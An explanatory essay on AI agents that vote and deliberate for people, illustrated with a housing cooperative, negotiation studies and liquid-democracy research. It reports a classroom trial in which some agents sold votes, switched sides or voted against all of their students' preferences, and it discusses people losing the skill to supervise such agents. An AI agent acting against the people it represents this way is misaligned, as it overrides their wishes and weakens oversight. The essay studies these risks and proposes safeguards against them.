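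The people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while people represented by Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of 28 people who were represented once by each model, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers trading small items, and Anthropic sells both models. Still, the finding suggests that Ana might keep a weak agent for years because its results don't look wrong to her.

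Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference in Anthropic's market, but stubborn agents gained influence in the budget discussions. One possible reason is that a buyer can leave an aggressive seller and look for another, while members of a cooperative can't leave the discussion without giving up their say.

In *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the Stanford students' agents bargained over votes in a simulated legislature on three shareholder proposals that had divided the class. The agents had previously matched their students on 62% of votes. Each agent had 100 tokens, which it could use to pay other agents to change their votes. Students could read their own agent's log but could not redirect the agent or veto a deal. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software cast the promised vote, regardless of what the agent wrote later.

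One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two. The student thought a good legislator would have done the same for him. Another agent sold its vote on every proposal, and a third voted against all of its student's preferences without a clear reason. The agent mentioned earlier changed sides on the issue that mattered most to its student. Many agents bribed others that already agreed with them. In the cooperative, for example, opponents of the insulation levy would have to turn ten of the 110 yes votes to defeat it, and paying the 90 members who already oppose it would achieve nothing.

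This was a classroom trial, and the tokens had no value outside the game. The organisers don't know which of their rules caused the odd behaviour, and they want to repeat the trial with different rules. The trial can't show how often agents would make such mistakes, but it is a good reason not to let software enforce agents' deals without asking anyone.

### When members tell their agents too little

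Members also affect their own influence by how much they tell their agents. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* models two people who each decide how much to reveal. If a person wants θ and the model would assume μ by default, her agent on average asks for

λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ rises from 0 if she reveals nothing to 1 if she reveals everything. The group adopts the average of the two agents' requests. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that decision and what she wanted, plus the cost of informing her agent.

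The main result is that neither person reveals everything, and that people who disagree reveal more than people who agree. Suppose Ana and Ben have to set the monthly payment into the repair fund, and the model's default is 50 euros. Under the cost formula from the paper's simulations, with ten euros as the unit of distance, the results are:

| What they want | How much each reveals | What the agents ask for | Decision | Decision without agents |
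|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 80, Ben 20 | 8/9 | about 77 and 23 | 50 | 50 |
| Ana 80, Ben 80 | 2/3 | 70 and 70 | 70 | 80 |

When the two people disagree, each works hard to stop the other from pulling the decision away, and their agents' errors cancel out. When they agree, each relies on the other to do the explaining, and they end up with a payment that neither wanted. The group's total preference loss is never lower with agents than with direct participation, but agents can still be worthwhile if taking part directly takes enough effort. In the second row, they are worthwhile if each person's loss from that effort is more than about 2.1 times the loss from missing the desired payment by ten euros.

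The paper covers only two people. If the same formulas are applied to a larger group whose members all want 80 euros, each person's explanation affects the average less, so each explains less. With 18 or more members, nobody tells their agent anything, and the payment is the model's default of 50 euros. Real members may be more conscientious, since many people vote even though one vote rarely matters. But the calculation suggests that agents can get a decision badly wrong even when all the people they represent agree.

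A member whose views are close to the model's default can tell her agent almost nothing and still have it represent her fairly accurately, while a member with unusual views has to do more work for the same accuracy. No limit on votes would remove this inequality. Someone near the default may even do better with agents than without them, because other people's poorly informed agents pull the decision towards what she wants.

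### Many agents on one model

If most members use agents on the same model, the model's leanings can affect the result like a large bloc of votes. Suppose 30 of the cooperative's 200 members have told their agents nothing useful about the levy. Their votes count the same as anyone else's, but the model's default decides all 30, and none of these members chose that position. If each of the other 170 members is equally likely to vote yes or no, the levy passes about 99% of the time when the default is yes and about 1% of the time when it is no. By comparison, Ana's own vote changes the result only about 6% of the time, even if everyone else is equally likely to vote either way.

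Discussion among agents could make this worse. Anthis and colleagues cite one study in which agents with different political positions drifted towards their model's leanings as they debated, and another in which groups of agents developed biases that no single agent had. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on mixed groups of people and AI usually assumes the agents are independent, although agents that belong to one company may act together.

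### When delegation makes a group more accurate

Research on liquid democracy helps explain when concentrated votes do harm. In liquid democracy, each person can vote directly or give her vote to someone else, who can pass it on along with any others he has received. On the online platform of Germany's Pirate Party, one professor received so many votes that, as Der Spiegel put it, his "vote was like a decree". The review *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) cites evidence that some delegates in decentralised organisations have also gained considerable voting power.

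Most of this research concerns questions with a right answer, such as whether insulation would save 500 euros a year, rather than questions without one, such as whether members should spend their money on insulation.

If 101 people judge the savings claim independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If everyone instead gives their vote to an expert who is right 70% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 70%. Delegating looks sensible to each person because the expert knows more than she does, but when everyone delegates, the group loses the information in their independent judgments.

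*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which delegation is safe in large groups. Any one person's share of the votes must become negligible as the group grows, and the people who end up voting must be clearly more competent on average than the whole group. The paper proves that several plausible patterns of delegation meet these conditions. An earlier, more pessimistic result was that if people delegate only to better-informed people in their own social network, any delegation rule that sometimes beats direct voting risks serious harm in other cases.

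People may also delegate too much. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, prove that a group with known experts can always improve its accuracy by delegating sparingly. But in their laboratory experiment, participants delegated two to three times as often as the theory recommends, and liquid democracy did slightly worse than majority voting in three of four comparisons. These differences were too small to be reliable on their own. In simulations based on the data, however, when the two methods disagreed, majority voting was right more than two-thirds of the time.

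A second experiment, in which people judged which way dots were moving on a screen, produced the same pattern. Letting people abstain did better than majority voting in the laboratory and nearly as well in the dots experiment. This suggests that an agent with little information on a factual question should abstain or ask its user rather than copy a popular delegate.

Average accuracy can also be misleading when voters react to the same news. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that delegate before a public report comes out and vote afterwards. Suppose 201 members are each right 60% of the time, whatever the report says. If they vote independently, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. Now suppose they delegate their votes, in nearly equal shares, to 101 people who are each right 95% of the time if the report is accurate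 and 40% of the time if it is misleading. If accurate and misleading reports are equally likely, these delegates are right 67.5% of the time on average, more than the members' 60%. But the group is nearly always right when the report is accurate and nearly always wrong when it is misleading, so its decision is right only about half the time.

Agents that run on the same model may behave like these delegates, because a misleading report can fool all of them in the same way. One solution Gilbert and colleagues propose is to delegate only to someone who is better informed in every case. For agents, this means testing them on both misleading and honest proposals and reporting the results separately.

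### What the cooperative should provide

The board can't make all agents equally good, but it can reduce how much the differences matter. It should first tell members when an agent is speaking. Otherwise, Ana might spend an evening answering an objection that an agent wrote, and the member it represents may never reconsider it. Providers should also tell the board which model each agent uses. The board should publish only how many agents use each model, because someone who knew which model a particular member's agent used could write a proposal to exploit it.

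Limits on length and turns deal with several of the advantages that Anthis and colleagues found. Every participant could have up to 100 words per round, and the software could randomize the speaking order each time. All agents should have to state their member's preferred figures, so that agents with numerical instructions don't have an advantage. Anthis and colleagues suggest a "speaking budget", such as ten contributions to use at any point. This would let agents save their contributions for the end, when speaking seems to count for more, but nobody has tested how it would affect influence.

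The decision rule can make an agent's stubbornness less useful, even though a word limit can't prevent it. Suppose five members want monthly payments of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 euros. Both the average and the median (the middle figure) are 60. If the last member demands 200 instead, the average rises to 84, while the median stays at 60. The cooperative could therefore let agents discuss the reasons but set the payment at the median of the figures that members submit. This is harder for a budget with several parts, because the medians for each part may not add up to 100%, and any adjustment again gives members some room to act strategically.

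The board should ban agents from selling votes for money or tokens. Trading one vote for another is harder to judge. If Ana cares about the levy and Ben about bicycle storage, a trade can help both, but it may leave the other 198 members worse off. The cooperative could instead use storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella, one of Mooers's co-authors, proposed. Members who skip a ballot they don't care about get an extra vote to use on a later one. The Stanford agent that sold one vote to gain influence over two others did something similar, but with storable votes it would not have needed to find a buyer or negotiate a price.

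If the board allows trades, members should confirm each one, and everyone should be able to see it. Members should also write the rules themselves. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes an earlier experiment in which agents designed their own constitution, expanded it from under 200 words to almost 10,000 in twelve sessions, and spent nearly all their debates on procedure.

Members who can't pay for an agent need a free one of adequate quality. To check its quality, the board could repeat the budget experiment, giving the same member profiles to the free agent and the best paid one and comparing how close the results come to what the members wanted. The board can't rely on complaints, since the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's market didn't notice their disadvantage. The free agent needn't run on the most expensive model. Among the Gemini models, the choice of model mattered less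 than the instructions, so a good interview and sensible default instructions may help more than a more expensive model.

Offering a free agent could, however, lead most members to use the same model. The provider could reduce this risk by offering several models and assigning one at random to members who have no preference. The board can track concentration by squaring each model's share of the members who use agents, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. With shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the squares add up to 0.42 and the result is about 2.4, which means the cooperative has about as much variety as it would with 2.4 equally popular models.

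This number will be too optimistic if different models have the same leanings. Before an important ballot, an auditor should give every model in use the proposal with an empty profile and record how it votes. Suppose all the models favour the levy, and 30 agents that plan to vote yes report that they know little about their members' views. If the result stands at 110 to 90, ten changed votes would erase the majority, so the 30 members they represent should vote by hand before the poll closes.

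Members who want to take part themselves, rather than through an agent, need enough time. The Stanford legislature updated every three seconds, too fast for a person to read the offers and reply. One participant in the study by Anthis and colleagues struggled to keep up with the "AI bots" even in a discussion designed for people. The cooperative could let each round last two days, give people and agents the same word limit, and accept contributions on paper or by phone. It should also hold back the agents' messages until the round closes, so that Ana doesn't find 150 replies waiting when she starts to write her own.

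## Whether votes and deliberation should be delegated at all

Suppose the cooperative has solved all these problems. Ana's agent has a clear mandate, nobody can tamper with it, and it always votes as she would. Some people would still object to it, for three reasons.

### People who stay away don't learn from the others

One objection is about what happens to people when they discuss a decision:

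1. Deliberation is valuable partly because it changes the people who take part.
2. It can't change someone who stays away.
3. Ana stays away when her agent deliberates for her.

On this view, even a perfectly accurate agent costs Ana and her neighbours something.

There is good evidence that discussion changes people's political views. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend of discussion. Afterwards, Republicans and Democrats disagreed less on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who are hopeful about voting agents, accept that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, and don't just have them ready for an AI to discover.

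If so, neither the delegate standard nor the informed one makes up for a missed meeting. Suppose Ana opposes the insulation levy, and a neighbour tells the meeting that the cold roof has caused mould in her child's bedroom. Ana would have changed her mind if she had been there. A delegate agent still votes no. An agent that follows the informed standard votes yes, so Ana's vote supports a levy she still opposes.

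The agent could tell her about the mould and ask again, so she might change her mind without going to the meeting. But her neighbours can't question her, and she can't tell them anything her agent doesn't know. Tantum Collins argues in *Democracy on Mars 3* that democracy should also bring a community together and create mutual respect, which a system can't do if it only adds up individual preferences. Fulay and colleagues concede that their shareholder agents mostly add up preferences, and that nobody knows whether models could simulate the result of a real discussion.

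How much is lost through delegation also depends on whether Ana would have taken part without an agent. If only 40 of the 200 members were going to take part, agents for the other 160 take nobody away from the discussion. But if 25 of those 40 also send agents, only 15 people are left to learn from one another, and 185 agents can outvote them using opinions their members formed before the meeting. The board could reduce this problem by sending everyone the main arguments after the meeting and keeping the poll open for another week.

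### Voting as a personal duty

In 1861, John Stuart Mill wrote that a citizen's vote has "no more to do with his personal wishes than the verdict of a juryman". The objection based on this idea has three premises:

1. A voter's task is to judge what is best for everyone, rather than to report what she wants.
2. A person who has a duty to judge must do the judging herself.
3. A prediction of Ana's judgement is not a judgement by Ana.

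If all three are true, her agent can't do her duty for her, even when it picks the option she would have picked.

The philosophers Domingo García-Marzá and Patrici Calvo hold a related view in their book *Algorithmic Democracy*. According to Borrás's summary in *La colonización algorítmica de la democracia* (2024), they argue that democracy has moral value as well as practical uses, because people exercise their autonomy, responsibility and freedom by taking part.

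Mill's description fits some votes better than others. Someone voting on prison policy is deciding mostly about other people's lives. A small shareholder votes because she owns part of a company, and nobody expects her to ignore her own interests. The levy is in between, since Ana has to consider both her savings and her neighbour's mould.

A person also doesn't have to carry out every duty herself. Ana can pay an accountant to file her tax return, because all that matters is that the return is correct. But a juror can't send someone else, because the defendant is entitled to a verdict from the people who heard the evidence. Some countries allow proxies in national elections, but a voter who tells her proxy which candidate to vote for has already made the judgement herself, and the proxy only delivers it.

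Ana can also judge in advance. If she has decided, after thinking about it, that the cooperative should make any repair that pays for itself within ten years, her agent applies her judgement when it votes for the levy to fund a repair that pays for itself in eight. If the agent instead infers a yes from her age, her income and a remark about heating, she hasn't judged anything.

The objection doesn't rule out elected politicians, though they also decide things their voters have never considered. When a member of parliament votes on a bill, at least one person has judged it and can be asked why. When a model predicts Ana's vote, it is possible that nobody has judged the question. This is the strongest part of the objection. Many voters give their choice little thought, but that doesn't answer it, because neglecting a duty doesn't make it one that software can perform.

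### Losing the ability to supervise

Fulay and colleagues also discuss "gradual disempowerment", a term they take from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. The worry is that people could lose real influence over decisions even if AI acts in their interest at first. For Ana's agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who stop making a kind of decision gradually lose the knowledge it requires.
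2. They need that knowledge to supervise an agent that decides for them.
3. If nobody can supervise an agent, it can stop serving people without their noticing.

Every vote might be right for years while Ana's control over the agent declines.

Some evidence for the loss of knowledge comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22% of those they did without AI after its use became routine. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop. Rymon (2025), in *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, describes a similar "skill fade" among people who monitor automated decisions, along with a tendency to defer to the machine.

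The effect on supervision can be calculated. Suppose a provider tests its agents by comparing their votes with members' own answers. Let *k* be the chance that a member's answer matches the view she would hold if she understood the issue, and let *a* be the chance that her agent's vote matches that view. If their errors are independent, the member and the agent agree with probability

*ka* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *a*).

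| Members' knowledge (*k*) | Score of a perfect agent | Score of an agent that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 56% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

When members know the subject, the test easily separates a good agent from a poor one. At 0.60 their scores differ by only four points, which is about the margin of error when all 200 members vote on three test proposals each. At 0.50 the test is useless. It also fails if members adopt their agents' opinions, as some participants in Fell's energy study did, because the scores then rise even if the agents are getting worse.

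People who have never made these decisions lose little knowledge by delegating them. Few small investors vote, and Fulay and colleagues think agents could give them more influence and even teach them something by explaining an unexpected vote. That is possible, but few of Habermolt's users ever corrected their agents.

Schneier and Sanders say the most basic concern about AI proxies is that people could lose their democratic abilities. They think people might accept forgetting how to drive once cars drive themselves, but probably not forgetting how to govern themselves. They also note that everyone already leaves most public decisions to institutions, and that few parents, for example, read the books their children's schools assign. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* raises the concern that this kind of deference also prepares people to give up their judgement on moral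 questions. Leaving the choice of books to a school board is safer than leaving it to an AI in one way, because somebody on the board still has to know about books.

Not every member needs to supervise every vote. The cooperative could draw 20 of its 200 members at random for each ballot and require them to vote by hand. With 40 ballots a year, each member would be drawn about four times. Their votes would count as usual, they would stay in practice, and the provider could compare their choices with how their agents would have voted. Members would spend a few hours a year on this, which seems reasonable for checking that the agents still work.

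### The case for political proxies

In all three objections, the alternative to an agent is a member who takes part. But many people don't take part now, and turnout is often lower among those with less money. Schneier and Sanders argue that if everyone had equal access to an AI proxy, these people could have a more equal say.

Elected representatives are also imperfect proxies. Each district shares one representative, so a group that is a minority in every district may never elect anyone. Voters also tell their representatives very little. A British member of parliament represents about 73,000 voters. If she spent 1,000 hours a year asking them what they think, each voter would get about 49 seconds. An agent could easily ask Ana four two-minute questions a year, and it would only have to listen to her.

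The physicist César Hidalgo proposed the most ambitious version in 2018, a senate with as many software senators as citizens, each learning from one person. Schneier and Sanders imagine something similar, with millions of proxies debating and voting on laws. They point out that a popular idea can now fail in a referendum because its wording is slightly wrong, and its supporters may have to wait years to try again. Proxies could consider many versions of a proposal and ask their users about the points that matter most to them.

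Consulting people more often doesn't give them more power if someone else chooses the questions. Calvo (2022), in *Gemelos digitales y democracia*, sees promise in Hidalgo's plan but asks who would write the laws that the software senators vote on. He also worries that adding up the data available about people could replace the agreement they might reach by talking. His remedies include regular public reports on what the algorithms do and whom they affect, with figures that auditors can check.

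In their book, García-Marzá and Calvo are more favourable to personal digital twins than to "virtual politicians", programs that supposedly stand for office themselves. But according to López González (2025), in *Desafíos Éticos y Políticos de la Democracia Algorítmica*, they also warn of a superficial simulation of democracy and of companies that promote the technology for their own benefit. Borrás thinks they slightly romanticise public debate before algorithms, when interest groups manipulated opinion too. Hidalgo wants the twins to help people take part in more decisions, and has said the idea is never to "offload the democratic process to a senate of digital twins".

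The number of decisions could become a problem. Schneier and Sanders suggest that future ballots could have hundreds of items. David Altman, in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, expects AI to make it much cheaper to draft citizens' initiatives and campaign for them. He fears that this will weaken public deliberation and turn referendums from a safety valve into a source of instability. Voting agents would make this worse, because voters' attention is one of the few remaining limits on how many proposals a country can vote on. Altman's proposals include a cooling-off period, according to democracy.community's *Will AI Produce a Permanent Plebiscite?*. That would help if people used the time to talk, but it would achieve little if their agents waited and then voted the same way.

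Schneier and Sanders also suggest proxies for children, animals and future generations. These would be advocates rather than representative agents in the sense used here, because an animal or an unborn person can't correct a proxy's mistakes or withdraw its mandate. The people who write the proxy's instructions decide what it treats as the interests of those it speaks for.

The case for delegation is therefore strongest where someone would otherwise have no say and where there are too many decisions for her to consider. It is weaker where she could take part with a little help.

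### Advice without delegation

Collins describes an AI adviser that could, for example, point out that a voter wants both lower taxes and better schools, explain what each would cost, and help her decide which matters more.

Whether advice is enough depends largely on how many votes a person must cast. Suppose Ana takes two hours to read the papers for a ballot, but five minutes to read a good summary and vote. For forty ballots a year, advice would cut her time from 80 hours to about 3 hours and 20 minutes, and delegation could save only that remaining time. An investor with 300 proposals a year would still need 25 hours with advice, which few people would spend on small shareholdings.

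Advice has its own risks. Collins asks where helping someone face a contradiction ends and persuading them begins. Ana might also accept every recommendation without thinking, but because she has to act on each one, she can notice a bad recommendation more easily than a bad vote cast for her without her seeing it. Advice also suits the many people who would rather take part themselves.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

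Another way to deal with people's limited time is to ask a smaller group to spend more time on a question. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* points out that participants get paid time and extensive information, while busy voters may have to rely on instinct. Before its 2018 referendum on abortion, Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens, which recommended liberalising the law. About 66% of voters then chose to remove the constitutional ban.

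Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who co-wrote the shareholder proposal, and the economists Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart have suggested "investor assemblies", in which about 150 randomly selected investors would discuss ethical trade-offs and write guidelines for fund managers. Fulay and colleagues consider AI representatives a possible complement to such assemblies. An assembly can develop a shared position that no investor held beforehand, while agents can reflect the differences between millions of people.

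Assemblies are expensive, and the people who accept an invitation may differ from those who refuse. Powerful companies might also try to influence the members. Even a perfectly random assembly can reach a different result from a full vote when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of investors favour a policy, a sample of 150 will contain a majority for it only about 87% of the time. It makes more sense for an assembly to write the proposal or explain the arguments, and then let everyone vote.

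An assembly also changes only the people in it. If the United Kingdom held 100 assemblies of 150 people every year, only about one voter in 50 would serve during 60 years of adult life. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on deliberation and selection by lot. Landemore has explored ways to include more people. According to Rymon, she believes AI could help hundreds of thousands of people deliberate online by translating, summarising and directing comments to the right participants. People would still have to exchange reasons themselves.

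The cooperative is small enough to combine these methods. It could draw 12 members to question the engineer and prepare two versions of the levy, with and without instalments. Everyone else could read their report, ask a chatbot about it and vote.

### Which decisions to delegate

| Decision | What is at stake | Can the group reverse it? | Value of taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine shareholder motion | Little for each investor | Usually, at a later meeting | Low, since investors rarely meet |
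| The cooperative's levy | 4,000 euros per member | Until the work starts | High, since neighbours have to live together |
| Public consultation | Varies, and officials make the final decision | Often, before the rule takes effect | High for people with relevant experience |
| National election | Control of the government for years | Usually not before the next election | High |
| Jury verdict | The defendant's freedom | Only through an appeal or a similar procedure | Essential |

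Routine shareholder motions are the best place to begin delegating votes. The investor seldom deliberates on them and has no strong civic duty to do so, and her agent would mostly replace a fund manager who knows nothing about her views. The main concern is that delegating would leave investors less informed, but most know little about these motions already. An agent that only gave advice wouldn't provide most of the benefit, because there are too many proposals for her to decide on herself. The agent should ask her before voting on a takeover or merger, which is hard to reverse and may affect thousands of employees.

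For the levy, the strongest objection to delegation is that members who stay away don't learn from their neighbours. With 40 ballots a year, advice from an agent would provide most of the benefit of delegating. An agent's vote on the levy would still be better than none for a member who is ill or works nights, provided she has told it what she thinks.

Officials hold consultations to learn things they don't know. If a model writes Ana's comment from her profile without asking her, they mostly learn what a model would guess about someone like her, which they could find out by running the same model themselves. Helping Ana write or translate her own comment would provide nearly all the benefit of having a model write it for her.

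The design of the consultation may matter more than the agent. During the Yellow Vest protests in 2019, the French government and the protesters ran rival consultations using the same company's software. Rymon writes that the government's version had four fixed themes and no debate, while the protesters' version had eight themes and let people make and discuss proposals. An agent could have filled in the government's questionnaire for Ana, but she might have thought of a better question while taking part in the protesters' consultation. Public bodies would also need staff who can run such a process well. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation with AI.

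All three objections apply strongly to a national election. Delegation would save a voter only a few hours every few years, and a fault in one popular model could change the government. Voters could get almost all the benefit from an agent that only advised them. A permanent senate of agents would handle thousands of votes, far too many for people to decide themselves with an agent's advice, but that volume also makes the loss of knowledge more dangerous. Even Lavi, who wants every citizen to have such an agent, would keep a constitution that is hard to change and use separate procedures for decisions of different importance.

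Jurors should not delegate at all. A juror has to judge the evidence she has heard, and she may change her mind when another juror notices something she missed. A prediction based on her profile would decide the case on what she believed before the trial, which fair trials are meant to prevent. Jurors should not rely on a chatbot's advice either. In England and Wales, it is a crime for jurors to research their case during the trial, because the defendant can't answer evidence that he never sees.
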